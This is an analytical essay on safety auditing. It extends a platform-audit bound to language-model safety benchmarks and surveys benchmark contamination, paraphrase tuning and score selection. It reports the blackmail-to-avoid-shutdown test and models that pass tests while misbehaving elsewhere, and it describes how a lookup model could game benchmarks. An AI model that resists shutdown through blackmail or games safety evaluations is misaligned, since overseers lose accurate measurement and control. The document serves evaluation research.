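The difficulty is that η has to hold for every x. A low average error rate gives no protection, because the platform can put all its recommendations on one mislabelled item. To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues had five annotators judge each of 3,901 candidate sentences. Agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and at least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label on all but 22 sentences, which the team dropped. If an audit kept items like those 22, a single one with a wrong label would be enough for a platform to exploit.

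Burnat and Davidson make this point themselves, using a lower illustrative kappa of 0.82, and warn auditors not to turn it into an η of 0.18. They propose two alternatives. The auditor can check every variant until it is sure of each label, which makes η zero. Or, for each variant, it can put an upper limit on the probability that the label is wrong, and use the largest limit as η.

The probability method is weaker than they suggest. Suppose there are 20 harmful items, each in its own class, and each has an independent 18% chance that the auditor labelled it harmless. The chance of at least one mistake is 98%. The auditor publishes the labels first, so a platform that knows its own content can look for a mislabelled item and recommend only that. The mislabelled share of its recommendations is then 1, not 0.18. The bound of 0.402 holds on average for a platform that chooses its mix without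 regard to the auditor's errors, but it is meant to cover platforms that exploit them.

A few annotators can't establish a low error probability either. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three annotations per variant. If three independent annotators all agree with a label, this shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 63%. Lowering that bound to below 18% would take 16 unanimous annotators.

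### When α is low

A single class that the detector handles badly can make the bound useless. If every version in some harmful class scores 0.05 or less, α is at most 0.05, and a measured score of 0.20 gives a ceiling of at least 4, which excludes nothing. Taking the maximum over a class doesn't help when all its scores are low.

Burnat and Davidson therefore want the auditor to publish the maximum for every harmful class and flag any class whose maximum falls below a threshold set in advance. The auditor should exclude the flagged classes from the overall bound and report them as uncertified until it has a better detector. This keeps the bound useful for the remaining classes, but the bound then omits any harm in the excluded ones, so readers also need the list of uncertified classes.

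How finely the auditor divides the variants also affects α. Dividing a class into smaller ones cannot raise a variant's worst-case score, because each variant shares its class with fewer others, but it can lower α. In a six-variant example, a stricter equivalence test separates the two variants of H2, which score 0.85 and 0.10. The 0.10 variant becomes its own harmful class, and α drops from 0.85 to 0.10. At a score of 0.20, the ceiling rises from 0.235 to 2. Changing the protocol can therefore lower a platform's score while making the guarantee useless, and auditors who compare scores before and after such a change will be misled unless they also compare α.

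### Checks and synthetic results

In one of several computer checks of the bound, Burnat and Davidson listed all 53,130 strategies that mix six variants in multiples of 5%, and compared H with M/α for each, using α = 0.85. H never exceeded M/α under worst-case scoring. Under direct scoring, the largest excess was 0.882, from a platform that uses only a harmful variant scored 0.10 (1 − 0.10/0.85 = 0.882). The test makes direct scoring look especially bad because it uses the class maximum's constant. With direct scoring's own constant of 0.10, there would be no violation, but the ceiling would be useless.

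A grid could miss a counterexample between its points, so Burnat and Davidson used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution, to search the full range of mixes in five catalogues. Z3 found no violation of the worst-case bound and a way to manipulate the direct score in each of the five. A second program, cvc5, gave the same answers to all 15 queries. These searches mainly confirm that the code matches the algebra, since the written proof already covers every catalogue and every mix.

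The simulations give a better idea of how much harm the repair might prevent. Burnat and Davidson generated 500 random catalogues, each with five harmless and five harmful classes, and found the most profitable mix that passed at τ = 0.20. Mean true harm was 1.00 under direct scoring, 0.266 under the class mean and 0.116 under the class maximum. The gap between direct scoring and the maximum exceeded 0.76 in every catalogue.

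These scores and utilities are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson gave every harmful class a profitable version that the detector misses, so direct scoring was bound to do badly. They also gave every harmful class a version that the detector catches easily, and α was never below 0.75. Real catalogues may lack one or both of these features. The 500 results show that the gap isn't limited to one hand-made example, but they don't measure how large it would be on a real platform.

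An example built from HateCheck is slightly closer to practice. It has three harmful classes of three sentences each, covering expressions of hatred and direct threats, and one harmless class of neutral statements. The sentences and harm labels are real, but the utilities are again invented, and the scores come from a simple rule that gives the three sentences in each harmful class 0.92, 0.64 and 0.37. At τ = 0.20, true harm is 0.472 under direct scoring and 0.172 under the class maximum. Even under direct scoring, the platform can't reach a harm of 1, because its lowest-scoring threat scores 0.37, which is above τ, so it has to mix the threats with harmless content.

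The example requires equivalent sentences, but the HateCheck labels don't establish equivalence. Röttger and colleagues asked annotators whether each sentence was hateful, not whether two sentences meant the same thing, and they deliberately varied the vocabulary within each category. Two threats against the same group may therefore both be hateful without being equivalent versions of one item. An auditor would have to validate the equivalence classes separately.

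### What the proof leaves out

The strategy x distributes recommendations over the variants on the published list, so the bound does not cover variants missing from it. Suppose a platform starts generating voice-overs for its videos, but the auditor's list includes only captions and thumbnails. If 30% of recommendations go to harmful voice-over versions that the audit does not count, true harm can be 0.30 above the certified bound.

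The model also excludes attacks on the detector, because the proof takes the scores m(v) as given. If a platform learns that a faint visual pattern makes the detector miss emaciated bodies, it can add the pattern to every version of a video, including the one that would have set the class maximum. Burnat and Davidson also leave to other work the problem of users who coordinate their clicks to manipulate a recommender.

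They briefly sketch a negotiation over the protocol in which the platform asks the auditor to recognise more kinds of change as equivalent. If the changes preserve meaning and harm, this can only raise the worst-case score, so the platform gains nothing. Smaller classes lower the score, so a platform that understands the method would instead argue that a translation or a new caption makes a different item. If the auditor agreed and kept the budget at 0.20, the platform would pass more easily, and α might collapse as it did in the six-variant example.

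The bound also doesn't account for sampling error. It uses the platform's exact mix of recommendations, but a real auditor sees a sample or relies on the platform's records. If an auditor estimates M as 0.20 from a few hundred recommendations, putting 0.20 into the formula doesn't give a guaranteed limit. The auditor first needs an upper confidence limit on M.

Repeated audits give the platform more ways to mislead the auditor. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates firms that report a figure in each of twelve rounds. If the auditor checks every third round and the firm knows the schedule, the firm can report honestly in those rounds and shift its figure by 0.05 in the others without the auditor finding a discrepancy. Keeping a random schedule secret prevents this.

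A firm can also report on fewer cases. For a reported rate near 0.5, the auditor's allowance for chance is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and 0.10 with 100, so a report that is off by 0.05 passes the audit only with the smaller sample. Taking the worst score in each class would not prevent either tactic, since both concern what the firm reports and when.

### Fixing α before the platform moves

The auditor must publish α, along with the variants, classes and scores behind it, before the platform chooses x. A constant fitted to direct scores afterwards can fail when the platform changes x. In the worked catalogue, a platform that shows only the manipulated variant of H1 has a harm of 1 and a score of 0.15, so an auditor who knew the true harm could choose γ = 6.67 to make the bound exactly 1. If the platform then switched to the manipulated variant of H2, its score would fall to 0.10 and the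 bound to 0.67, but the harm would still be 1.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, similarly requires a platform to declare its targets before seeing the outcomes. It shows that successful appeals set a lower limit on wrongful removals. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the reversals were correct. That would contradict a limit of 3% declared in advance, but a platform that chose its limit after seeing the outcomes could have declared 5%.

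The list of variants has to stay fixed too. If an auditor took the maximum only over the versions that the platform currently shows, the platform could withdraw the version of H2 that scores 0.85, keep the one that scores 0.10, and lower the class maximum to 0.10 with no change in harm. To prevent this, the auditor has to keep counting the withdrawn version's score.

The scores must also stay the same after the auditor calculates α. If the platform could alter the content so that the highest score in H2 fell from 0.85 to 0.30, the true ceiling at a score of 0.20 would be 0.67, but the certificate would still give 0.235. By assumption, the platform in the model chooses only how much of each variant to show and can't change any variant's score. A developer can change the scores by retraining a language model.

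## How a developer can tune a model to a benchmark and its rewordings

A developer that retrains its model can lower a benchmark score without meaning to. Test prompts or rewordings of them can end up in the training data by accident. A team may also train on prompts that resemble the test, or release whichever version of the model scores best. A team that wanted to cheat could train on the published prompts and their paraphrases. For safety tests, researchers have documented accidental overlap, training on similar prompts, and selection by score. The evidence for deliberate training on paraphrases comes from experiments on capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and programming.

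### Accidental overlap

Because safety datasets often share prompts, a developer can easily train a model on benchmark prompts by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching models to refuse in a psychologically informed way. Its training portion contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, because both draw on public safety datasets. The researchers dropped those prompts and their variants from the test, leaving 403 basic prompts.

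Rewordings of benchmark prompts are harder to find in training data than copies, because the usual check looks for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses this check to compare the training data for its AI-agent guardrail with two safety benchmarks, and finds no shared run of ten words. That makes copying unlikely. But the three sick-note requests in the opening example don't share a run of ten words either, so a developer could train a model on two of them and still pass this check against a benchmark that contains the third.

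*StepGuard* (2026) describes another guardrail for agents. Its developers compared the training and test instructions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more, where 1 is the maximum. The developers also removed training examples whose software tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, retrained the model, and saw no systematic drop in its scores. Retraining is the better test, since a similar training example may not have helped the model, but it requires access to the training data.

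Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched far more text for duplicates in meaning. They used the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition covers rewordings and more general problems with the same solution, so it is broader than the equivalence in Burnat and Davidson's proof.

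The researchers computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each benchmark item and each training dataset, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of the training text. A language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked those flagged as duplicates. When the researchers compared the first model's judgments with their own labels for 190 pairs, they found that it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of one kind of true duplicate. The duplicate counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

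The search found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed many duplicates.

The Olmo developers had tried to prevent this with a tool that removes text matching benchmark items, described in their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). They ran it mainly on the later part of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same procedure to the duplicates they had found, it removed 5.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. OpenAI's check for GPT-4, which looks for 50 shared characters, removed the most of any single method, at 6.5% and 0.3%. All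 the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

These percentages somewhat understate what filters can do, because the Olmo developers had already deleted whatever their tool caught in the data they ran it on. But the percentages show that running more filters of the same kind would remove little of what is left. Some exact copies also got through. One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, though the developers have since fixed this.

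### Why held-back items may not reveal tuning

Suppose a tester publishes half of a benchmark and keeps the other half secret. If a developer tunes its model to the published half, the model won't necessarily score higher on that half than on the secret one. Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment that shows when this happens. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general.

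| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% and 29.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% and 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (paraphrased puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% and 49.3% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by almost 22 points on the half that the model had never seen in any form. A tester who compared the two halves would find no gap and might conclude that nobody had tuned the model. Similar subject matter doesn't explain the gain, because training on the closest non-duplicate items in the corpus barely changed accuracy.

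Those runs used only duplicates, so the researchers also tried a more natural mixture. They had estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a typical MBPP problem. They mixed duplicates of each of the 125 MuSR items in the seen half into ordinary training data at that rate, so 500 in 10,000 examples were duplicates. After ten passes through the data, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data.

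That rate is realistic for simple coding exercises, but the search had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. Every item in the seen half had its own four duplicates, so one benchmark made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model's score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

The evidence that these gains stay within one benchmark is weaker than the evidence that they occur. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark paired with MuSR was close to what random guessing would give, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Training on MBPP duplicates helped on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, which suggests that the model learned some real programming. Training on rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped on any benchmark.

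Spiesberger and colleagues didn't study refusals, but a result on safety prompts supports the same conclusion. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained small classifiers to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. On held-back prompts from datasets the classifier had trained on, its AUC was 0.997. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) When Fomin tested on a dataset left entirely out of training, the AUC was 0.912. The classifier had apparently learned in part what each dataset looks like. Held-back prompts couldn't reveal this because they look like the rest of their dataset.

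Some safety benchmarks also contain so many near-copies that held-back items would hardly be new. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. If a tester held back a random half of AdvBench, many of the held-back prompts would have near-copies in the public half.

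Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways a benchmark score can become inflated, and argue that a private test set prevents only one of them, the leak of the test items. A model can still score well on private items by learning the pattern they share with the public ones. If a safety benchmark consists of short, blunt requests that name a crime, for example, a model might learn to refuse requests of that form. It would then refuse the private items too, but still comply with a longer, politer request for the same thing.

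### Training on similar items

Anthropic has documented a case involving its own released models. In its agentic misalignment test, a model acts as an agent in a fictional setting and has a chance to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic first tried to fix such behavior by "training against the eval", for which it generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test.

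In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

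Anthropic got the same improvement from another dataset less than a twentieth of the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on this dataset also did better in the audits. So two models can have the same score even though one has become safer in general and the other mainly on the test. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

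How far safety training carries over to new situations seems to depend on the training method. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about good AI behaviour helped in situations quite different from those in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. Training on documents that portrayed aligned or misaligned AI changed a model's behaviour in situations close to the training material, but the choice between the two kinds of document made little difference in chat and agent tests.

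Training can also make a model worse outside its target area. After the *PsychoSafe* training, a model refused 17.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another safety benchmark, down from 59.0%. The researchers suggest it treated those prompts as outside the scope of what it had learned.

### Choosing the version that scores best

A team can improve its score without training on anything related to the test by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose the team saves ten versions, each of which fails on 5% of harmful requests. On a test of 100 prompts, any one version has about a 12% chance of failing on two or fewer. The chance that at least one of the ten does this well is about 72% if their errors are independent, and lower in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts.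 The team can then report a failure rate of 2% or less for a version that is no safer than the other nine.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, is a disclosed example of something similar. These models can label a prompt "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each. With a single mode throughout, the published scores average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). The rival PolyGuard-Qwen-7B averages 87.0, so Qwen3Guard's lead over it depends on switching modes.

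There is a fair argument for switching modes between benchmarks, because they draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. But someone who uses the model to filter real prompts has to pick a mode in advance, so their results will be closer to the single-mode averages.

### Deliberate training on published paraphrases

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much a developer could gain by training on rewordings. They had a strong language model reword each test item, ran an overlap check on the result, and had the model reword the item again if the check flagged it. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the rewordings. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A related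 coding model of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

A small model had matched the leading model of 2023 on these tests, and the standard overlap checks did not detect the reworded questions in its training data. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions gave a score of 80.9%, nearly as high as training on English rewordings. Larger changes to the test material raised scores less. The coding model reached only 48.2% when Yang and colleagues trained it on solutions translated from Python into C.

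Yang and colleagues did this as an experiment, and no developer is known to have done it to a safety benchmark. It would probably be easier there, because the right response to nearly every prompt in a benchmark of harmful requests is to refuse, whereas each MMLU question has its own answer. A model would only have to learn to recognise the benchmark's prompts. Testers can catch a model that refuses everything by adding harmless prompts, but not one that refuses only prompts in the benchmark's style.

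Tuning a model to a benchmark and its rewordings would also take little data. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built has only 1,850 prompts, counting every form of every intent, while Anthropic's first attempt at training on test-like scenarios used about 10,000 transcripts. If a tester publishes every wording so that others can reproduce the worst-case score, a developer gets a complete list of the prompts it has to train on to lower that score.

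### Telling tuning from sensitivity to wording

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually look for a gap between a model's results on public prompts and its results on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have been trained on the public prompts or overfitted to their style, but accepts that the gap doesn't prove this.

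For some of the models, much of the gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. At least 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that approved everything would score at least 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Llama Guard 3 8B approves most prompts, and its score falls from 51.1% to 24.8%. But Young's totals imply that it catches 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may have no real gap. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B catches about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, so its gap is real and still needs an explanation.

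The new prompts may simply be harder. Young designed many of them to hide a harmful purpose behind a business or research setting, and they aren't rewordings of the public ones. One public prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. The second would probably be harder for a guard that had never seen either, and some people wouldn't be sure that it was harmful.

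In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) used a control that the guard-model study lacks. They wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They accepted the new set only after checking that models older than TruthfulQA did about equally well on both sets, that neither people nor a trained classifier could tell the two apart, and that the questions were similar in meaning. They then tested twenty models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Since the two sets were about equally difficult, familiarity with the public questions is a much more plausible explanation for this gap than for Young's results.

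Even a fair set of rewordings can produce a gap in scores without any tuning. Golchin and Wetter found that models that look safe on popular safety datasets comply far more often when the same requests are reworded. This could mean that developers tuned their models to those datasets, or that safety training in general relies too much on obvious warning signs.

Models also fail on original wordings and succeed on rewordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions together with checked paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed much more. On TruthfulQA, one small model had the same accuracy whether the researchers graded its answer to the original wording or its majority answer across wordings. The two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions, but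 the gains and losses cancelled out. These benchmarks measure capability, but Zhou and colleagues found that refusals vary with wording too.

This suggests checking whether the model fails more often on the paraphrases than on the canonical prompts. Suppose a tester has 200 intents, each with its canonical prompt and one paraphrase. If a model complies only with the paraphrase for 14 intents and only with the canonical prompt for another 14, that is ordinary sensitivity to wording. If it complies only with the paraphrase for 24 and only with the canonical prompt for 4, it refuses the canonical prompts more often. Tuning could explain this, but canonical prompts also tend to be blunter and so easier to refuse. The tester can then run the same prompts on a model that predates the benchmark. If the older model also splits 24 to 4, the wording probably explains the difference. If it splits evenly,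 tuning becomes more likely, although the newer model may also differ in its general safety training.

Faghih and colleagues found lopsided results in real models. All 13 scored three to six points lower on GSM8K when the researchers averaged over wordings, whereas on TruthfulQA five improved and eight got worse. The GSM8K drop would be expected if the models had seen the original problems, but it could also arise if paraphrasing makes a mathematical problem slightly less clear.

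A test for tuning should compare the result on the canonical prompt with the average result over rewordings, not the worst one. The worst result over a set that includes the canonical prompt cannot be better than the canonical result, so a gap between them is not evidence of tuning.

Reciting test items is stronger evidence that a model was trained on them than any score gap. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval and their reference solutions with none of that text in its input. When the researchers counted recited items as wrong, the model's average over 20 capability benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. The recitation is hard to explain unless the test items were in the training data, though it doesn't establish that anyone put them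 there on purpose.

A model trained only on rewordings of a benchmark may never have seen the original text and so be unable to recite it, as Yang and colleagues point out. If a developer trains on every published wording of every intent, the model can also do equally well on the canonical prompts and the paraphrases, and perhaps on held-back items too, as Olmo 3 did on MuSR. To rule out such training, a tester needs access to the training data, or prompts drawn after the developer fixed the model.

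## Whether the platform proof carries over to language models

Burnat and Davidson's proof does not carry over to language models as it stands. It requires every harmful class to keep a score above zero whatever the measured party does, but a developer can train its model until every published wording scores zero. A weaker bound holds for language models, but it has to include the share of real requests whose wording nobody tested, which is probably close to 1 in open chat.

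### How the settings differ

| | Platform audit | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the version | The platform | The user |
| What the measured party changes | How often it shows each version | How the model responds to each prompt |
| What the score measures | How harmful a detector finds the content | How often a judge flags the model's responses |
| Number of versions | A finite, published list | Practically unlimited |
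| When the scores become final | Before the platform moves | When the developer finishes the model, often after the prompts are public |

These differences change what a low score means. The video that encourages starvation is harmful whatever the platform does, so if every version scored zero, the detector would have failed. A model that refuses every request for a forged sick note also scores zero on that class, but possibly because it has become safe. The proof divides the score by α, the lowest class maximum among the harmful classes. For a language model, α is zero whether the model is perfectly safe or has only learned to pass the test, so the division is impossible.

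Burnat and Davidson write that if a platform engineers a harmful class that scores close to zero, "no metric-level certificate can repair this without redesigning the measurement process." This would be an unusual attack by a platform, but a language model developer normally produces such a class by doing safety training on published prompts.

The size of the set matters too. When a platform can create new versions by a known set of changes, Burnat and Davidson let the auditor add every version those changes can produce. That may work for spelling changes, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 pieces each. Although almost all of them are gibberish, nobody can list the ones that ask for a forged sick note.

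One part of the proof carries over, with the user replacing the platform as the party that picks the version. Suppose the developer has finished the model, and users choose among the tested wordings in any proportions. The average score over those wordings can't exceed the maximum, so the worst-case score is an upper bound on the average for every such choice.

### A bound that includes the untested share

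This is enough to derive a bound for language models. Burnat and Davidson don't give one, so the derivation is original here. Let H be the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. The bound uses three other quantities:

- E is the worst-case score. Here each wording's score is its flagged rate, the share of its responses that the judge flags, and each intent counts in proportion to its share of harmful requests.
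- s is a lower limit on judge sensitivity.
- u is the untested share, the fraction of harmful requests whose wording lies outside the tested set.

Take a tested wording that gets a harmful response a fraction h of the time. The judge flags at least s × h of the responses, since false alarms can only add to the flags. So h is at most the flagged rate divided by s. No tested wording has a higher flagged rate than the worst one for its intent, so the tested wordings together contribute at most E/s to the harm rate. The untested wordings contribute at most u, which they would do if every one of them got a harmful response. Therefore

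H ≤ E/s + u

No step depends on how the developer trained the model, so the bound holds for every model, tuned or not.

The limit s has to hold for the released model's responses to each tested wording, though, not just on average over some older set of responses. Otherwise, a developer could train the model to give harmful responses that the judge overlooks. E should also weight each intent by its share of harmful requests. Suppose a model always fails on two of a benchmark's 100 intents. E is 0.02 if the tester counts all intents equally, but it should be 0.30 if those two intents account for 30% of harmful requests. Requests for intents that the benchmark leaves out belong in u.

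Without further assumptions, no tighter bound holds in general. A model could store a list of the tested wordings, refuse every prompt on it, and comply with every other harmful request. Its worst-case score would be zero and its harm rate exactly u, so any bound below u at a score of zero would be wrong for this model.

Such a lookup model would be easy to build. Zhou and colleagues wrote all their rewordings in advance as fixed strings, partly because a model asked to rephrase a harmful request tends to refuse or distort it, so every model got identical text. A short program could get a perfect score by comparing incoming messages with those 1,850 strings. A tester could expose this trick by adding a comma, but a bound also has to hold for subtler versions of it.

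*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the same weakness in fairness audits of web platforms. An auditor queries a model on some inputs to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The platform can then switch to any model in a family it has declared, as long as the new model gives the same answers to those queries. The gap runs from −1 to 1, so it can differ by at most 2 between two models. If the family contains every possible model and the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the gap can still differ by 1.8, whichever 10% the auditor chose. The same argument applied to a harm rate gives a possible difference of u.

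Godinot and colleagues also analysed "dictionary" models, which store answers for a limited number of inputs and give a default answer to the rest. When the memory is large and the audit is small, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. They extended this result to models that can fit any answers on a modest set of inputs and still do well elsewhere, as many large models can. Their experiments used simple models on tables of data about exam results, income and reoffending, so they don't show how easily anyone could do this with a language model. But a tester who doesn't know what a developer might have built has to allow for any model, which is the case the theorem covers.

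Adding more prompts to the public list is little help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of real use. After m random draws from the test distribution, any estimate of the real risk has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

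(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference in harm rate between trigger inputs and the rest. For the lookup model, every harmful request that is off the list is a trigger, so ε = 0, δ = u and L = 1. The error is then at least u/4 however many test prompts the tester draws. Srivastava proves a much weaker limit for testers who choose their own queries, since the model can't know in advance what they will ask.

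### Closed menus and open chat

The bound can be useful when users have little freedom over wording. Consider a letter-writing service in which users pick a type of letter, a reason and a recipient from menus, and software turns their choices into a prompt. With 20 types, 15 reasons and 10 recipients there are 3,000 prompts, and a tester can run them all. Suppose that s = 0.9, that E = 0.02, and that 5% of harmful requests arrive through a free-text box. The bound is then

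0.02/0.9 + 0.05 = 0.072

Most of the bound comes from the free-text box. Removing the box would lower the bound to 0.022, while halving E would lower it only to 0.061. Training on the test prompts does not invalidate this bound, because most users send those same menu prompts. A developer that makes the model refuse every harmful menu prompt has made the menu part of the service safe.

In open chat, users type whatever they like. Suppose the tested wordings account for 2% of harmful requests and the model refuses every request that uses them. Then E = 0 and u = 0.98, so the bound is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing despite the perfect score. A better judge wouldn't lower the bound.

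The 0.98 figure is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured u for a public chatbot. Kaur offers some indirect evidence from AdvBench, HarmBench (another set of harmful prompts) and 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On one measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. But the log reflects ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts, so the benchmarks may resemble real harmful requests more than everyday ones. I still expect u to be high, because a request counts as tested only if its wording is on the list, and people rarely type the same long sentence twice. Strictly speaking, even a sentence on the list is a different prompt when it appears in the middle of a conversation.

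The reason to use the maximum is that users may switch to whichever wording works, but users who can do that can usually also switch to wordings outside the tested set, which the maximum does not cover. If users' habits were known and stable, the tester could instead weight each tested wording by how often people send it, and this average would give a bound at least as tight as the maximum.

Suppose someone posts a successful free-text request for the letter service on a forum, and the share of harmful requests that come through the box rises from 5% to 40%. The bound rises from 0.072 to 0.42, although the model and its score haven't changed. For an attacker who keeps inventing new wordings until one succeeds, u is effectively 1. So the maximum gives full protection only where users must choose from the tested wordings.

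### What a developer would have to prove

A developer could reasonably object that real models aren't lookup tables. Safety training on one wording usually affects the response to similar ones, so the true harm rate in open chat is probably far below 0.98. To derive a bound from this, the developer would need a limit on how much worse the model does on untested wordings than on tested ones.

Let d be such a limit: for every intent, the harm rate on any untested wording exceeds the highest rate among the tested wordings by at most d. If the benchmark covers every intent, the earlier argument then gives

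H ≤ E/s + u × d

With d = 1, this is the same as the earlier bound. With d = 0.05, the open-chat bound falls from 0.98 to 0.049. Nearly all of the safety claim then depends on d, which has to cover wordings that nobody has tried. A small d would be justified only if the model had what Kaur calls "structural safety", a tendency to avoid the harm itself, rather than just "behavioral safety", the refusal of particular formulations.

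### Mapping every wording to one representation

A safeguard could convert each prompt into a standard label for its intent and give the model only the label. The model would then treat all wordings with the same label alike, so d would be zero for them. The developer would have to prove that the model receives no other information about the original wording, and that every harmful wording gets a suitable label. The second is harder to prove, because a labelling program can behave like a lookup model, labelling the published wordings correctly and the rest wrongly. If it could label 3% of harmful requests as harmless, the bound would have to include that 3%.

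*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, uses part of this design. It compares each request with examples of deployer-defined intents and gives the closest examples to a language model, which assigns an intent. A handler for that intent then supplies instructions to the model that writes the response. The instructions convey the detected intent, but the design does not require the intent label to replace the user's words, so two requests with the same label could still get different responses.

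The label could also be a sentence. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a safety classifier writes a short summary of what the user wants before deciding whether the prompt is harmful. Under the paper's grading instructions, a summary fails if it leaves out a detail that changes the harm, such as the target being a minor. A guarantee would require the mapping from prompts to summaries to meet this standard for every wording.

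The model may already contain a suitable representation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On three safety benchmarks, the probes reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The experiments did not include attacks designed to fool the probes.

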